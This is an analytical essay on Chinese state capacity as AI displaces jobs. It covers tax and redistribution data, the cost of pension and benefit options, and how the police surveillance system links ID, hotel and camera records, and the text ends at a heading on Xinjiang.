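# China's state capacity, redistribution and surveillance in the age of AI

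## What is state capacity, and how does the Chinese state use it?

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, including by raising money, gathering information and enforcing rules. The Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs (together, the party-state) can build a railway network in a few years and monitor 1.4 billion people, yet they struggle to tax households. Artificial intelligence (AI) could take over work that many Chinese people now do for a living, which economists call displacement, and it gives officials cheaper ways to monitor people. What happens to those who lose out depends partly on the state's ability to support or control them, and partly on what its leaders want.

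### The parts of state capacity

Political scientists disagree about what counts as state capacity. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, start from the tasks that almost everyone expects of a modern state: defence, internal order, the basic infrastructure of an economy, and raising revenue. They identify three abilities underlying these tasks: extractive capacity, which is the ability to raise revenue; coercive capacity, which is the ability to keep order and make people comply; and administrative capacity, which covers making policy, delivering services and regulating business. All three depend on information, since a tax office has to know who earns what and a police force has to know who is where.

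For the question of AI and jobs, it is more useful to divide state capacity slightly differently, into raising and spending money, gathering information, coercing people, and steering firms. AI affects these unequally. It makes information much easier to gather and sort, but has little direct effect on people's willingness to pay more tax.

Hanson and Sigman also warn against judging capacity by results, because the outcome looks the same whether a state is unable to do something or its leaders have decided against it. China's cash benefits for the poor are small, for example, and much of the disagreement is over whether the party-state is unable to pay more or unwilling to.

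Most later work builds on the distinction between despotic and infrastructural power that the sociologist Michael Mann drew in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984). Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do "without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups". Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and get decisions carried out across the whole territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with a Red Queen who can have anyone's head off but has trouble getting at people once they are out of her sight. China's emperors likewise had unlimited power in principle but were weak at a distance. Modern democracies, by contrast, can tax wages at source and enforce a rule almost anywhere within a day, but their leaders cannot seize an opponent's property on a whim.

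Mann combines the two dimensions into four types of state: feudal (low on both), imperial (despotic power only), bureaucratic (infrastructural power only) and authoritarian (high on both). China today is close to the authoritarian type. The state used its despotic power in the tech crackdown of 2020 to 2022, when it halted the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute and all but wiped out the for-profit tutoring industry (Singer and Sheehan, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, 2025). It showed its infrastructural power by building 40,000 kilometres of high-speed rail in under sixteen years (Nicholas Bequelin, *Shooting the Suns*, The Ideas Letter).

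Mann thought, though, that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had probably given up some infrastructural power in exchange for their despotic power. He noted that neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did, perhaps because people cooperate less when they have no say in how they are governed.

By the usual measure, tax revenue as a share of GDP, the Chinese state is strong. Lü and Zhang (2026), in *Taxation and Governance in Contemporary China*, report that this share rose from under 10 percent in 1994 to over 20 percent by 2020. In 2018 the average was about 15 percent for authoritarian countries and 21 percent for democracies, so China collects roughly as much as a democracy does. But firms pay more than 90 percent of the total, and they pass much of the cost on in prices, where customers hardly notice it.

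The government was able to close the tutoring industry, but it has been more cautious about taxing households. Since 2006 it has repeatedly raised the income at which personal income tax begins, which reduces the number of people who pay. Marketplace (2024) reported that officials also keep putting off a nationwide property tax because it is unpopular. Lü and Zhang think that years of promising light taxes have made citizens more sensitive to any new tax, making it harder for the state to introduce one.

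This is probably partly inability and partly choice. In *State capacity and the income tax*, the China analyst Andrew Batson (2022), prompted by *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy* on the academic blog Broadstreet, uses a stricter test: the share of income tax in all tax revenue, since income tax takes a capable administration to collect. He notes that China is an edge case on this measure. The methods that work for taxing firms may also not work for households. Moore, reviewing a book on Chinese tax collection by the legal scholar Wei Cui, describes a system that relies on personal contact between collectors and taxpayers, with a weak basis in law and very little auditing. Such a system seems unlikely to work for hundreds of millions of households, even if the leadership stopped fearing their reaction.

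### Who decides, who pays and who competes

Beijing sets goals, and local governments carry them out and pay for most of them. In *Broke But Not (Yet) Bankrupt* (2025), the political scientist Minxin Pei calculates that from 2013 to 2024 provinces, cities and counties took in 54 percent of fiscal revenue and did 86 percent of the spending. Transfers from the centre fill much of the gap, but between 2020 and 2024 local governments could spend only 38 percent of that money as they saw fit. Pei argues more broadly that the top leaders' decisions achieve little unless millions of local officials act on them. If Beijing announced a new benefit for displaced workers, a county that may already be short of cash would have to administer it and pay for much of it.

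Scholars call the Chinese system "fragmented authoritarianism", meaning that authority is divided both between levels of government and among central agencies whose responsibilities overlap. *Artificial Intelligence and China's Authoritarian Governance* (Zeng 2020) notes that one street may have dozens of cameras belonging to different public bodies, which use incompatible video standards and are reluctant to share. China had the money and political will to build the world's largest camera network, but bureaucratic politics kept it from working as a single system.

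Four central bodies matter most for what follows:

- The Ministry of Public Security runs the police.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, controls online content, including what chatbots may tell their users. It is a Party office as well as a government one.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning commission, sets economic plans and coordinates AI policy across government.
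- The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security, the labour ministry, handles employment, training and social insurance.

The internet regulator and the planning commission have pulled AI policy in different directions. In April 2023 the regulator drafted rules for generative AI that would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Scholars objected in public and companies lobbied in private. The final rules, in July, were much softer, and the planning commission had become the second signatory, ahead of five other agencies. Signature order matters in Chinese government because it tracks influence over budgets and careers.

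Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle in which the leadership favours growth and loosens control when it feels technologically behind, then tightens control when it feels strong. They argue that the release of the DeepSeek-R1 model in early 2025 disrupted this pattern, because confidence in Chinese AI rose while the economy stayed weak. The cycle fits the record since 2017 well, but that record includes only a few turns, so the cycle is better treated as a tendency than as a rule for forecasting.

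Eight central bodies, led by the industry ministry (MIIT), signed the plan for AI in factories, the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). The signatories include the planning commission, the internet regulator and even the education ministry, but not the labour ministry.

### Stability and living standards

"Stability maintenance" is the official term for preventing and containing protest, petitions and other unrest. A Party body, the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, oversees the police, prosecutors and courts that do much of this work. At street level, stability maintenance relies on what officials call grid management. Cities divide neighbourhoods into small blocks, often of about a hectare, each with its own staff, who monitor residents and deal with broken streetlights and quarrels between neighbours. Bernot and Trevaskes stress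 in *Smart Governance, Smarter Surveillance* that service and surveillance grow together, because an app that makes benefits easier to claim also makes the claimant more visible. They add that poor coordination, thin training and uneven funding leave the system much less complete than comparisons with Orwell suggest.

Repression is only one of the Chinese state's tools. Bequelin describes the daily work of Chinese officials as spotting social forces that might become destabilising, then accommodating them, channelling them into forms the state controls, or suppressing them. In this account, economic growth is "the ultimate social pacifier". An official facing angry laid-off workers might pay their back wages and detain their organisers in the same week.

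Growth matters to the Party because of what scholars call performance legitimacy. The Party does not win competitive elections, so, the argument goes, people accept its rule largely because their lives keep getting better. Zeng names economic growth, social stability and ideology as the three supports of the Party's legitimacy, with growth the most important since the early 1980s. A booming AI industry would supply growth, but rapid job losses would threaten stability. Zeng describes the Party's enthusiasm for AI as a gamble that it will bring growth without too many job losses.

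This argument is hard to assess because nobody can measure legitimacy directly in a country where criticising the Party is risky. The slump of 2022 and 2023 offers a partial test. Growth fell to about 3 percent in 2022, crowds protested against Covid lockdowns that winter, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. In that period, the leadership relaxed its AI rules to help companies catch up, and the government temporarily stopped publishing the youth unemployment figure. This suggests that the leadership was worried about living standards, but it also appears to have survived the slump intact. The episode doesn't show that the Party would be in danger if incomes stalled for longer.

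### AI Plus and its targets

AI Plus is the central government's plan to spread AI through the economy, public services and government. It began as a slogan, and in July 2025 Singer and Sheehan still described it as "more like a policy meme" than a policy. The following month the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued a full text covering six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The livelihoods section has a few sentences on jobs. The governance section includes using AI for early warning in public security and for identifying information online. The planning commission coordinates the plan.

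The State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025) sets a target for the adoption of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" (agents are software that carries out tasks on its own). The rate should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. People often quote these numbers as if they were targets for AI's spread across the whole economy, but the actual target is narrower. It is also vaguer, because the Chinese text adds *deng* ("and the like") after the devices and agents, which leaves the list of applications open. The English translation quoted here, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, but the original uses one term, *pujilü*, for both. The document gives no number for 2035, only the aim of having fully entered an "intelligent economy and smart society".

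Outsiders can't say exactly what would count as meeting the 70 percent target. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, notes that there is no guidance on how to measure penetration. The text does not specify whether the 70 percent is of people, households, firms or devices. Smart terminals include AI phones, connected cars, robots and wearables, so a country could get much closer to the target just by replacing its old phones. Progress of that kind would be very weak evidence of how many clerks or machinists AI had displaced.

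Officials act on targets even when they are vague, as in Chongqing, a south-western municipality run directly under the central government. The Chongqing Municipal Government's local action plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), sets a target of passing 70 percent by 2026, a year ahead of the country, and 80 percent by 2027. An executive vice-mayor convenes the work, and named bureaus are responsible for each task. The police share responsibility for facial recognition and security at major events, and the labour bureau for monitoring employment at key firms and training the registered unemployed. The city is to fund the work by coordinating its own budget and seeking central support. A follow-up, the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), adopts the national target of over 90 percent for 2030.

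Local governments' eagerness to meet Beijing's targets is a form of state capacity, but it also wastes money. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on China's latest five-year plan describes local governments racing to build data centres to meet their targets, often with little regard for demand or for what the local grid could supply. Beijing has since moved to take back control over where data centres are built. An official judged on AI adoption also has much more reason to raise it than to ask how it affects employment.

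### What people mean by an "AI race"

Politicians in China and the United States talk about a race between the two countries, and they mean at least three different things by it. One is a race to build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. This is the usual meaning in Washington, where President Trump has promised that America will win and where Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, wanted "as large a lead as possible". Another is a race for the widest use of AI in ordinary firms and public bodies, which economists call diffusion and which is the aim of AI Plus. A third is a race for military advantage, a Chinese concern that Bequelin traces to 1991, when the American campaign against Iraq convinced Chinese officers that their own forces were decades behind.

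MERICS, a German research institute on China, contrasts China's pragmatic approach to spreading the use of AI with the billions that Americans are spending to pursue superintelligence. The two countries do differ in emphasis, but the contrast can be overstated. The State Council document that sets the adoption targets also calls for stronger basic models, better AI chips and very large computing clusters. Chinese officials use the language of rivalry too. In an article translated by David Cowhig (2026), Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, writes that countries now compete in technology mainly over AI, and that the great powers have made it a new field of strategic contest.

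A country can lead in one of these senses and trail in another. For workers, diffusion matters most, because a bookkeeper in Chengdu loses her job when her employer adopts software that can do it, whether or not the world's best model is Chinese.

### Compensate, control or slow down

A government has broadly three ways to deal with people whom AI displaces. One is to compensate them with cash, pensions, public services or help moving into other work. This requires revenue and administrators who can find those who have lost out, which is a problem for China because it has difficulty taxing households and its local governments have thin budgets.

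The Chinese state can control people by watching for discontent and breaking up protest before it spreads. This is what the party-state does best, and AI makes surveillance cheaper. But control does not make people any less poor, and it still costs money. Pei finds that local governments cut spending on domestic security in 2020 and 2021.

The state can also slow AI by making layoffs harder or restricting some uses of the technology. China's control over its firms makes this more feasible than in many other countries. But slowing AI would reduce growth and perhaps weaken China's position relative to the United States.

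Governments can combine benefits, policing and slower AI adoption, and using one changes how appealing the others are. Leaders have less need to use benefits to keep people calm if preventing protest becomes very cheap. Generous benefits leave less anger to police and reduce the pressure to slow adoption. Chongqing's plan already contains some of this mix. Under it, the labour bureau offers training courses and the police use cameras, but the published text gives no bureau the task of slowing adoption to protect jobs.

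## How much can China redistribute, and how much does it?

China's taxes, benefits and public services reduce inequality about as much as those of other middle-income countries. Most of that reduction comes from schools and health care, and very little from cash benefits, which are what someone who has just lost a job needs. The government has a weak income tax and indebted local authorities, but it controls much more of the economy than most governments. It could probably afford a modest rise in cash benefits easily, but a generous one would need new taxes. China's leaders have been slow to make even the modest increase.

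### How economists measure redistribution

Governments redistribute income through taxes, cash transfers, pensions and public services. Economists measure redistribution by comparing inequality before and after taxes and government spending. They usually use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. The coefficient equals the average income gap between two people picked at random, divided by twice the average income. A change of 0.01 in the coefficient is called a Gini point.

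*The Impact of Taxes and Transfers on Income Inequality* (Lustig and Wang, 2020) measures how taxes and benefits change income inequality in China, using 2013 income data from a survey of nearly 14,000 households. It starts with what people earned in the market, then subtracts taxes and adds benefits in stages, recalculating the Gini each time.

| Income measure | What changes at this stage | All China | Cities | Countryside |
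|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market income | Starting point: wages, profits, rent, gifts from relatives | 0.544 | 0.546 | 0.529 |
| Disposable income | Minus income tax and social insurance contributions, plus cash benefits and pensions | 0.509 | 0.495 | 0.504 |
| Consumable income | Minus taxes on spending, plus subsidies | 0.509 | 0.497 | 0.505 |
| Final income | Plus schooling and health care, valued at what they cost the government | 0.461 | 0.459 | 0.447 |

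The total fall in the Gini is 0.083, or 8.3 points. Average market income in the survey was about 20,600 yuan a year, so a Gini of 0.544 means that the incomes of two people picked at random differed by 22,400 yuan on average. After taxes, benefits and services, the average gap was about 17,900 yuan.

The method has known weaknesses. It assumes that people would have earned and saved the same amounts without the taxes and benefits. It also values a school at what the government spends on it, so a bad village school counts for as much as a good one with the same budget. It shows who gets what from the budget more reliably than how much better off they are.

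### Why two good studies disagree

*How Redistributive Is Fiscal Policy in China?* (Montalva Talledo, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank study, uses household data for 2018 and puts the reduction at 10.3 Gini points. That is near the median for upper-middle-income countries, the World Bank's category for economies such as Brazil and Mexico. Lustig and Wang are both co-authors of the study, so the gap between 8.3 and 10.3 doesn't come from rival schools of economists.

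Some of the difference between the two studies' results comes from how they treat pensions. Lustig and Wang counted all pensions as government transfers. A retired engineer with no wages therefore has almost no income before transfers, and her pension appears to lift her out of poverty. The World Bank's *China Economic Update* (2023), which previewed the later study, treats an employee's pension as her own deferred wages. It counts only the much smaller pensions of people outside the employees' scheme as transfers.

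The World Bank team left out most pension money, and pensions account for about 2 of Lustig and Wang's 8.3 points. That omission alone should have made the later figure smaller, so other differences between the studies must more than offset it. The World Bank team's data are five years newer, and it measured health benefits from the bills and reimbursements that households reported. Because the methods differ, the two results don't establish a rise from 8 to 10 points between 2013 and 2018.

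Both studies find that most redistribution comes through services. In Lustig and Wang's figures, schooling and health care account for 4.8 of the 8.3 points. The World Bank found that a little over 40 percent of the population receives more than it pays in when services are counted. If one counts only cash, everyone except the poorest tenth is a net payer.

The comparison with rich countries also changes when only cash is counted. In a Party journal article translated by Jia (2025) in *Cai Fang on Beijing's income equality playbook*, the economist Cai Fang notes that redistribution in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, cuts the average Gini from 0.473 to 0.324, or nearly 15 points. The OECD's standard measure leaves out schools and health care. The closest Chinese equivalent, the drop in the Gini between market and disposable income in the table above, is 3.5 points.

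Middle-income countries are a fairer comparison. The Center for Global Development's *Fiscal Policy and Income Distribution in China* (2020) gives a fall, including services, of 8 points for Chile, 11 for Brazil, 17 for Russia and 24 for Poland. Since Russia and Poland were also communist, a communist past doesn't explain China's modest figure.

A 45-year-old clerk who loses her job to AI gets nothing from free schooling if her child is grown up, and she can't pay rent with subsidised hospital care. These services may help her child's generation more than they help her. Lustig and Wang found that taxes on spending pushed some people below the poverty line. At a line of $5.50 a day, rural poverty rose from 39.2 percent before taxes and cash benefits to 42.7 percent after them, although the very poorest gained.

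### Pensions and the gap between city and countryside

Zheng Gongcheng and Feng Menglong argue that China's social security system redistributes too little. Zheng, the president of the China Association of Social Security, sits on the standing committee of the national legislature. Their paper came out in October 2026 in the journal of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Jia and Zhu translated part of it in *China's Social Security System Fails to Narrow Inequality, Chinese Scholars Argue*.

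China has two public pension schemes. Employees and their employers pay into one, while the other covers "residents", mostly farmers and city people without jobs, and runs on small personal contributions and government subsidies. In 2025 the employees' fund paid out 3,900 yuan a month per head, about 14 times the 276 yuan paid by the residents' fund. Health insurance is split the same way, but the gap is narrower. The employees' funds covered 84.1 percent of eligible hospital costs in 2025, and the residents' funds covered 66 percent.

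Part of the pension gap exists because employees paid in more. Zheng and Feng reply that farmers are owed a historical debt for their contribution to China's industrialisation. The argument is partly moral, and the fiscal studies can't settle it.

Zheng and Feng also say that pension and health contributions have widened income gaps, but Lustig and Wang found in their data that contributions cut inequality by more than a Gini point. The two claims may be compatible. Contributions come mainly from urban employees, who are richer than farmers, so they look progressive across the whole country. Within a scheme, they can still take a larger share of income from people who earn less. In the residents' health scheme, for example, people in the same place generally pay the same fee whatever they earn.

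What people receive depends a great deal on household registration (*hukou*), which classes each person as a resident of a particular place and has traditionally separated rural from urban families. *Does Income Redistribution Reduce Inequality of Opportunities?* (2025) uses 2013 data on 8,772 heads of household to estimate how much of China's inequality comes from circumstances that people don't choose, such as their parents' registration. It reports that pensions increased this share, because people with urban parents were more likely to have the better pension. If one treats pensions as deferred wages, the result reverses, and taxes and transfers reduce the share by nearly 3 percentage points. Whether the pension system counts as unfair therefore depends on the same accounting choice that complicates the national studies. Treating pensions as deferred wages is harder to justify for people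 from farming families who never had access to a formal job.

In Lustig and Wang's averages, direct taxes and cash benefits do nothing to close the gap between urban and rural incomes, and public services close it slightly. Urban incomes were 1.51 times rural ones before direct taxes and cash benefits, 1.52 times after them, and 1.46 times once schools and health care were included. Lustig and Wang conclude that taxes and spending widen the gap, since its share of total inequality rises from 18 to 20 percent. That seems too strong, because the share rises as a result of inequality within cities and within villages falling faster than inequality between them.

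### Why it is hard to raise more money

The finance ministry reported tax revenue of 17.64 trillion yuan for 2025, up 0.8 percent, according to Chinascope's *China Reports Decline in 2025 Fiscal Revenue, Sharp Fall in December*. Nominal GDP grew by almost 4 percent, so tax revenue fell as a share of GDP, to 12.6 percent. This share excludes social insurance contributions, which probably explains most of the gap with Lü and Zhang's figure of over 20 percent for 2020. Total budget revenue, which adds fines, fees and other income, fell 1.7 percent to 21.6 trillion yuan. Caixin's *China Posts First Fiscal Revenue Decline Since Pandemic* (2026) attributes the drop to non-tax income. Revenue rose again in the first two months of 2026, but by only 0.7 percent, according to ministry figures in Xinhua's *China's fiscal revenue up 0.7 pct in first 2 months* (2026).

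The way China taxes also limits how much it can redistribute. The World Bank calculates that in 2018, indirect taxes such as value-added tax brought in 35 percent of revenue, against 23 percent in the OECD. Personal income tax brought in 5 percent, against 21 percent. Poor households spend more of what they earn, so they lose at least as large a share of their income to taxes on spending as rich ones do. If Beijing raised value-added tax to pay for benefits, it would take back some of the money from the people it was trying to help.

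Income tax would be better suited to redistribution, but few people pay it. The tax-free allowance was about twice the average wage income per person, so most workers owed nothing. The richest tenth of Chinese people paid 2.8 percent of their income in income tax, compared with 8.1 percent in upper-middle-income countries and 27.5 percent in the OECD. To collect more, Beijing would have to lower the allowance or raise rates on a group that includes most of its officials, professionals and managers.

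Local governments used to make up the difference by selling land. In 2021 they took in 8.7 trillion yuan this way, almost as much as the central government's whole budget revenue. Then the property market collapsed. Land revenue fell in 2025 for the fourth year running (Reuters, 2026). The IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), which uses a narrower measure of land income, shows it falling from 2.4 percent of GDP in 2020 to 0.7 percent in 2025. Some local governments tried to collect more fines instead, which the IMF links to part of a 25 percent jump in non-tax revenue in 2024.

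Debt further limits how much China can redistribute. Official government debt was 68.4 percent of GDP in 2025. The IMF's wider measure, which includes borrowing by companies that local governments set up to borrow on their behalf, was 126.6 percent, and the IMF expects it to pass 150 percent by 2030. Local governments, which do most of the spending, raised 12.2 trillion yuan themselves in 2025 and received another 10.2 trillion from the central government, according to INP-WealthPK, a Pakistani business news service.

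Household registration makes it harder to support migrant workers who lose their jobs. Suppose a woman from rural Henan loses a job in a Shenzhen call centre. Her pension and health insurance may be with her home county, which is poor, while the taxes her employer paid went to Guangdong and Beijing. Shenzhen has little financial reason to support her if she might go home, and Henan has little money to do so. Central funding would solve much of this problem, as would benefits that move with the worker, which the World Bank recommends.

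### What the state could draw on instead

China's government owns large banks, energy companies, telecoms networks and a great deal of land, resources that few other governments have. Tax revenue alone therefore understates how much money it controls.

*Wang Xiaolu’s alternative tally of who gets China’s national income* estimates how much of that income the state controls by adding up government spending from all accounts, including land revenue, social insurance funds and the budget for state capital. Wang, an economist in Beijing, uses spending because official income figures leave out borrowed money and land sales. On this measure, the state's share of national income rose from 19 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2020. In the official accounts, the government's share of disposable income was only 16.4 percent in 2023.

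Counting borrowed money as part of the state's share is debatable, because a government that repays its debts has only spent the money sooner. Wang Xiaolu answers that much of the debt will never be repaid, so savers and taxpayers will bear the cost. That is plausible for the debt of many local borrowing companies but less so for central government bonds. Spending was also unusually high in 2020, a pandemic year, and the share has fallen modestly since.

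By his figures, the Chinese government spent about as much relative to GDP in 2020 as the average OECD government did. Social security, health and education took 33 percent of that spending, against 66 percent in the OECD. If China had spent the same total but given these three areas the OECD's share, they would have received roughly 27 percent of national income instead of about 13.5 percent. Much of China's other spending went on administration and investment. State-controlled investment, which includes investment by state firms, came to more than 26 trillion yuan that year, or 59 percent of the country's fixed investment.

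China could in principle pay for better benefits by building less. Some of that building has low returns, and the IMF wants the government to cut inefficient investment and support consumption instead. But this would put many construction workers' jobs at risk and hurt local officials whose careers have depended on building.

Wang Xiaolu also proposes moving state-owned assets into the social security fund. Zheng and Feng want to use state firms' profits for the same purpose. The State Council set a precedent in 2017, when it ordered many state firms to hand over 10 percent of their state-owned shares to social security funds. But shares only help fund pensions if they pay dividends or are sold. Many local state firms make little profit to pay out as dividends, and if the government sold a lot of shares at once, prices would fall.

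Borrowing is easier, because the central government could borrow for ten years at about 1.8 percent in 2025 and state banks buy much of what it issues. The IMF wants more fiscal stimulus until prices stop falling, followed by a long period of fiscal tightening. Borrowing is therefore a good way to get through a few years of heavy job losses, but a much worse way to fund decades of promised pensions.

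### What different promises would cost

The minimum living allowance (*dibao*) is China's means-tested cash benefit for poor households. It tops up a family's income to a local standard, which in 2025 averaged 832 yuan a month per person in cities and 621 yuan in the countryside. Fewer than 40 million people receive it. Even if all of them got the full standard, which they don't, the benefit would cost about 0.3 trillion yuan a year, or 0.2 percent of GDP.

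If the government paid everyone the urban standard of 832 yuan a month as a basic income, each person would get 9,984 yuan a year. For 1.4 billion people, that comes to about 14 trillion yuan, which is 10 percent of 2025 GDP (140.2 trillion yuan on the IMF's figures) and 79 percent of all tax revenue.

If China made a universal payment, it couldn't easily tax much of the money back from the better-off, because most of its workers pay no income tax. The net cost would therefore be closer to the gross cost than in a country with a broad income tax, such as Germany. The payment would also be too small to replace a city wage.

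Narrower options cost much less. The table assumes that about 180 million people draw the residents' pension and each gets the 2025 average of 276 yuan before any increase. The two rows on displaced workers use an invented figure of 50 million people, only to give a sense of scale.

| Option | People | Extra per month (yuan) | Cost per year (trillion yuan) | Share of GDP | Share of tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
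| Urban allowance for everyone | 1.4 billion | 832 | 14.0 | 10.0% | 79% |
| Residents' pension raised to the urban allowance | 180 million | 556 | 1.2 | 0.9% | 7% |
| Residents' pension raised to the rural allowance | 180 million | 345 | 0.75 | 0.5% | 4% |
| Urban allowance for displaced workers | 50 million | 832 | 0.5 | 0.4% | 3% |
| 3,000 yuan a month for displaced workers | 50 million | 3,000 | 1.8 | 1.3% | 10% |

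More than doubling the pensions of China's farmers would thus cost about half a percent of GDP. Even if all 320 million people who draw a pension from either scheme got the extra 345 yuan a month, the cost would be under 1 percent of GDP. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 10/2026* (2026), from a research institute at the Bank of Finland, describes a package of similar size that the IMF has examined: an extra 1 percent of GDP in social spending, mostly rural, combined with residency rights for migrants in cities. The IMF thinks that higher social spending and reform of residency registration could together raise consumption by up to 3 percent of GDP, because families would save less for illness and old age.

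Zheng and Feng's full programme would raise social security spending from 13.2 percent of GDP in 2024 to around 20 percent by 2035 and 30 percent by 2050. At today's GDP, the first step alone would cost another 9.5 trillion yuan a year. Redirecting money from investment could cover part of that, but a permanent increase this large would almost certainly require higher taxes on people with good incomes.

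The displacement rows are probably optimistic for a different reason. Workers who lose their jobs stop paying social insurance contributions and spend less, so revenue falls just as the government has to start supporting them. If AI raised company profits, corporate tax might make up some of the lost revenue, provided the profits stayed in China and local governments didn't return the tax as subsidies to attract the same companies.

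### Whether China's leaders want to pay

In August 2021 Xi Jinping gave a speech on "common prosperity", the Party's phrase for sharing the gains of growth more widely. He said that even a richer China must not promise too much, and warned against "the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". Later that year he pointed to Latin American governments whose spending, in his view, had led to stagnation, and added that benefits are hard to lower once raised.

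His second point is serious for a country whose population is ageing quickly. It counts against promising 30 percent of GDP by 2050 before working out how to pay for it. It is a much weaker argument against raising a pension of 276 yuan a month, because a modest increase would make few farmers in their seventies idle.

The common prosperity campaign did little to change taxes and benefits. Officials put pressure on technology companies, and Alibaba and Tencent each pledged 100 billion yuan to social causes. The legislature authorised trials of a property tax in October 2021, but the finance ministry shelved their expansion the following March. The official Gini coefficient was 0.466 in 2021 and 0.465 in 2024. Cai Fang considers anything above 0.40 too high. He argues that the state must redistribute more because wage policy alone is unlikely to bring the coefficient down that far, and he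 now connects this argument to AI.

Recent benefits suggest that the leadership objects more to large or open-ended payments than to cash itself. In July 2025 the government announced a childcare subsidy of 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three, with no means test. This showed that Beijing can set up a nationwide cash payment quickly when it wants to. But the subsidy is meant to raise the birth rate, and with fewer than 30 million eligible children it costs less than 0.1 percent of GDP. The minimum residents' pension has also been rising by about 20 yuan a year, reaching 163 yuan a month in 2026. At that pace it would take over two decades to reach today's rural living allowance.

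The government's choices in 2025 are harder to explain by a lack of money. It set aside 300 billion yuan for discounts to people who traded in old cars, phones and household appliances. The same sum would have raised the average residents' pension by half for a year. The discounts supported manufacturers, and the government could end them at any time, which it could not do with a pension rise. *How China's Economy Can Pivot to Consumption-led Growth* (Garcia-Macia 2026) names the weak safety net as one reason Chinese households are reluctant to spend, so a pension rise might well have increased consumer spending too.

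Interests probably matter as much as ideology. Zheng and Feng want to cut civil servants' pensions to about half of their final pay, the same proportion that private-sector employees get. Civil servants, including those about to retire, would have to draft and carry out that reform. Farmers have no independent union or party to represent them, and a leader who is confident that the police can handle protest has less reason to listen to them. Rapid job losses among urban graduates could put more pressure on the leadership, since graduates live close to the centres of power and many have parents in the Party. But that would give the leadership a reason to help graduates first, and farmers might be no better off.

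## What does China's surveillance system consist of, and what has AI added?

China's surveillance system consists of police databases, cameras, neighbourhood staff, identity checks and internet monitoring. Different agencies built the parts over about 25 years, and they still fit together badly. AI has made the data much easier to search, and officials now use it in policing, courts, prisons and censorship. There is much less evidence that AI can predict unrest, and most of that evidence comes from patents and sales pitches.

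### How the layers built up

Before 1979 the party-state had less need for technology to track people. Most city workers belonged to a work unit that kept a file on them, and household registration tied people to one place. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes how migration and privatisation weakened these controls. The protests of 1989 then convinced the leadership that it needed new ones.

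Police databases came first. In the early 2000s the Ministry of Public Security launched the Golden Shield Project to link police forces across the country and give them shared databases and command centres. Getting officers to share information was harder than building the network. *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) describes how each police branch used to run its own intelligence office and often withheld or discarded information that might help a rival. From 2004 the ministry planned new departments at every level down to the county to combine the branches' information. They follow a British model called intelligence-led policing, in which analysts' assessments guide where officers go and what they do.

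Beijing began trials of grid management, which divides the city into small staffed blocks, in 2004. Grid workers learn things that no database holds, such as who has fallen out with the neighbours or stopped leaving their flat. They now report through a phone app, according to the China Media Project, a group which studies Chinese media and propaganda.

The Skynet programme put police cameras on city streets from the mid-2000s, and about a decade later the Sharp Eyes programme extended the network to villages and small towns. Sharp Eyes is named after a Mao-era slogan that the masses have sharp eyes, and in some villages residents could watch the feeds on their own televisions.

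Identity rules tie all this to named people. The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* reports that people need their national ID to buy anything from a SIM card to a ticket for stand-up comedy. Records of these purchases may well be more useful to the police than video, because a train ticket comes with a name, an ID number and a time, while software still has to identify a face on camera, perhaps at night or behind a mask.

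Online monitoring depends mostly on private companies. The law makes internet platforms responsible for what their users post, so the platforms monitor users and censor posts on the state's behalf.

### From a hotel desk to an officer's screen

In 2018 Tsinghua University published a handbook on how the police should use big data, with screenshots of software from the police in Hunan province. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025), from a newsletter by journalists who used to work in China, goes through the handbook. In an invented example of how the system's parts would fit together, a woman with an old drug conviction takes a train from Henan to Changsha, Hunan's capital.

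1. She buys her ticket with her ID card, which creates a record of the journey.
2. A hotel clerk registers the same card. The police receive hotel check-ins in real time, including where guests have come from and how long they stay.
3. The software puts the hotel record into a standard format and matches it to her other data. The handbook suggests using a hash, a short code that a formula computes from several identifiers at once. The same inputs always give the same code, so the computer can look up one value without comparing names, card numbers and phone numbers across many databases.
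4. The software checks her against categories of people the police want to follow. Hunan's overview screen counted the ex-convicts, drug addicts and ethnic minorities in each district. A match sends local officers a warning that a "high risk" person has arrived.
5. An officer opens her file and can see her trips, her bank records and a diagram of whom she phones. This takes a login and internal permission, but no court order.
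6. Someone decides whether to knock on her door.

A camera can start the same process by matching her face. In 2020 a newspaper run by the Ministry of Public Security described how a Hangzhou system recognised a fugitive on the street and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. That case shows the system working well, but the police don't publish how many people it stops by mistake.

The third step is an obvious weak point, because if the clerk mistypes a number, the hotel stay attaches to the wrong person or to nobody. NetAskari says poor data entry used to be one of the system's main problems, because many officers lacked training and automatic collection was patchy. Its writers think the data have improved as more of daily life has moved onto phones, and they found that police in sensitive regions could locate them surprisingly fast. But foreign reporters in Xinjiang get far more attention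 than an ordinary guest in Changsha, so their experience may not be typical.

The sixth step still requires people. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, agrees with Minxin Pei that intimidation works best when a person turns up at the door. Software can cancel a train ticket, but police officers have to do the regular checks on dissidents.

### Xinjiang, the most intensive case

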